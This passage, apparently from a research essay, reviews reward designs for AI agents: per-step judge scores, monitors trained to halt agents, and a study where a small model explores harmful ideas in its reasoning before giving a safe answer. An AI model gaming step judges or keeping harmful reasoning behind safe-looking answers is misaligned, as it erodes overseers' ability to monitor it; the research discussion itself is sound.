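The judge also gives each step +1 if it was necessary, 0 if it was harmless but useless, and −1 if it took the task off course. This is sensible for opening apps, but it could discourage caution, and the reward has no term for harm to anyone. If the waiting-list task has five sub-goals, an agent that reaches them in five steps scores 1. One that also makes five calls to check that patients can reply scores 0.75, unless the judge counts the calls as necessary.

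Several 2026 projects do score harm, but mostly to train monitors rather than the agents themselves. *StepSafe* trains a monitor to decide at each step whether to let an agent continue, ask for clarification or stop it. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) trains a monitor on how harmful the whole conversation was, with an extra reward for staying silent when the user's goal is harmless. *StepSafe* also mentions RUBAS, by Loye and colleagues, which trains the agent itself by scoring complete runs on several aspects of safety.

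*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) compares the two kinds of reward more directly, in an experiment with a small chat model. The model learns to explore harmful ideas in its reasoning and then give a safe answer. It learned this much more easily when the reasoning and the answer were scored separately than when it received a single score at the end. The designers rewarded harmful content in the reasoning because of its purpose in the whole response, so a judge who saw only the reasoning would have penalized it. They could set the right score for each part only because they had first decided what the whole response should look like.

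None of these projects trained the same agent once on step scores and once on whole-run scores and then measured both its success and the harm it did. The loan experiment comes closest because it measured discrimination as well as decision quality. But both of its models received the same step scores, and they differed in whether later rewards could influence earlier steps.
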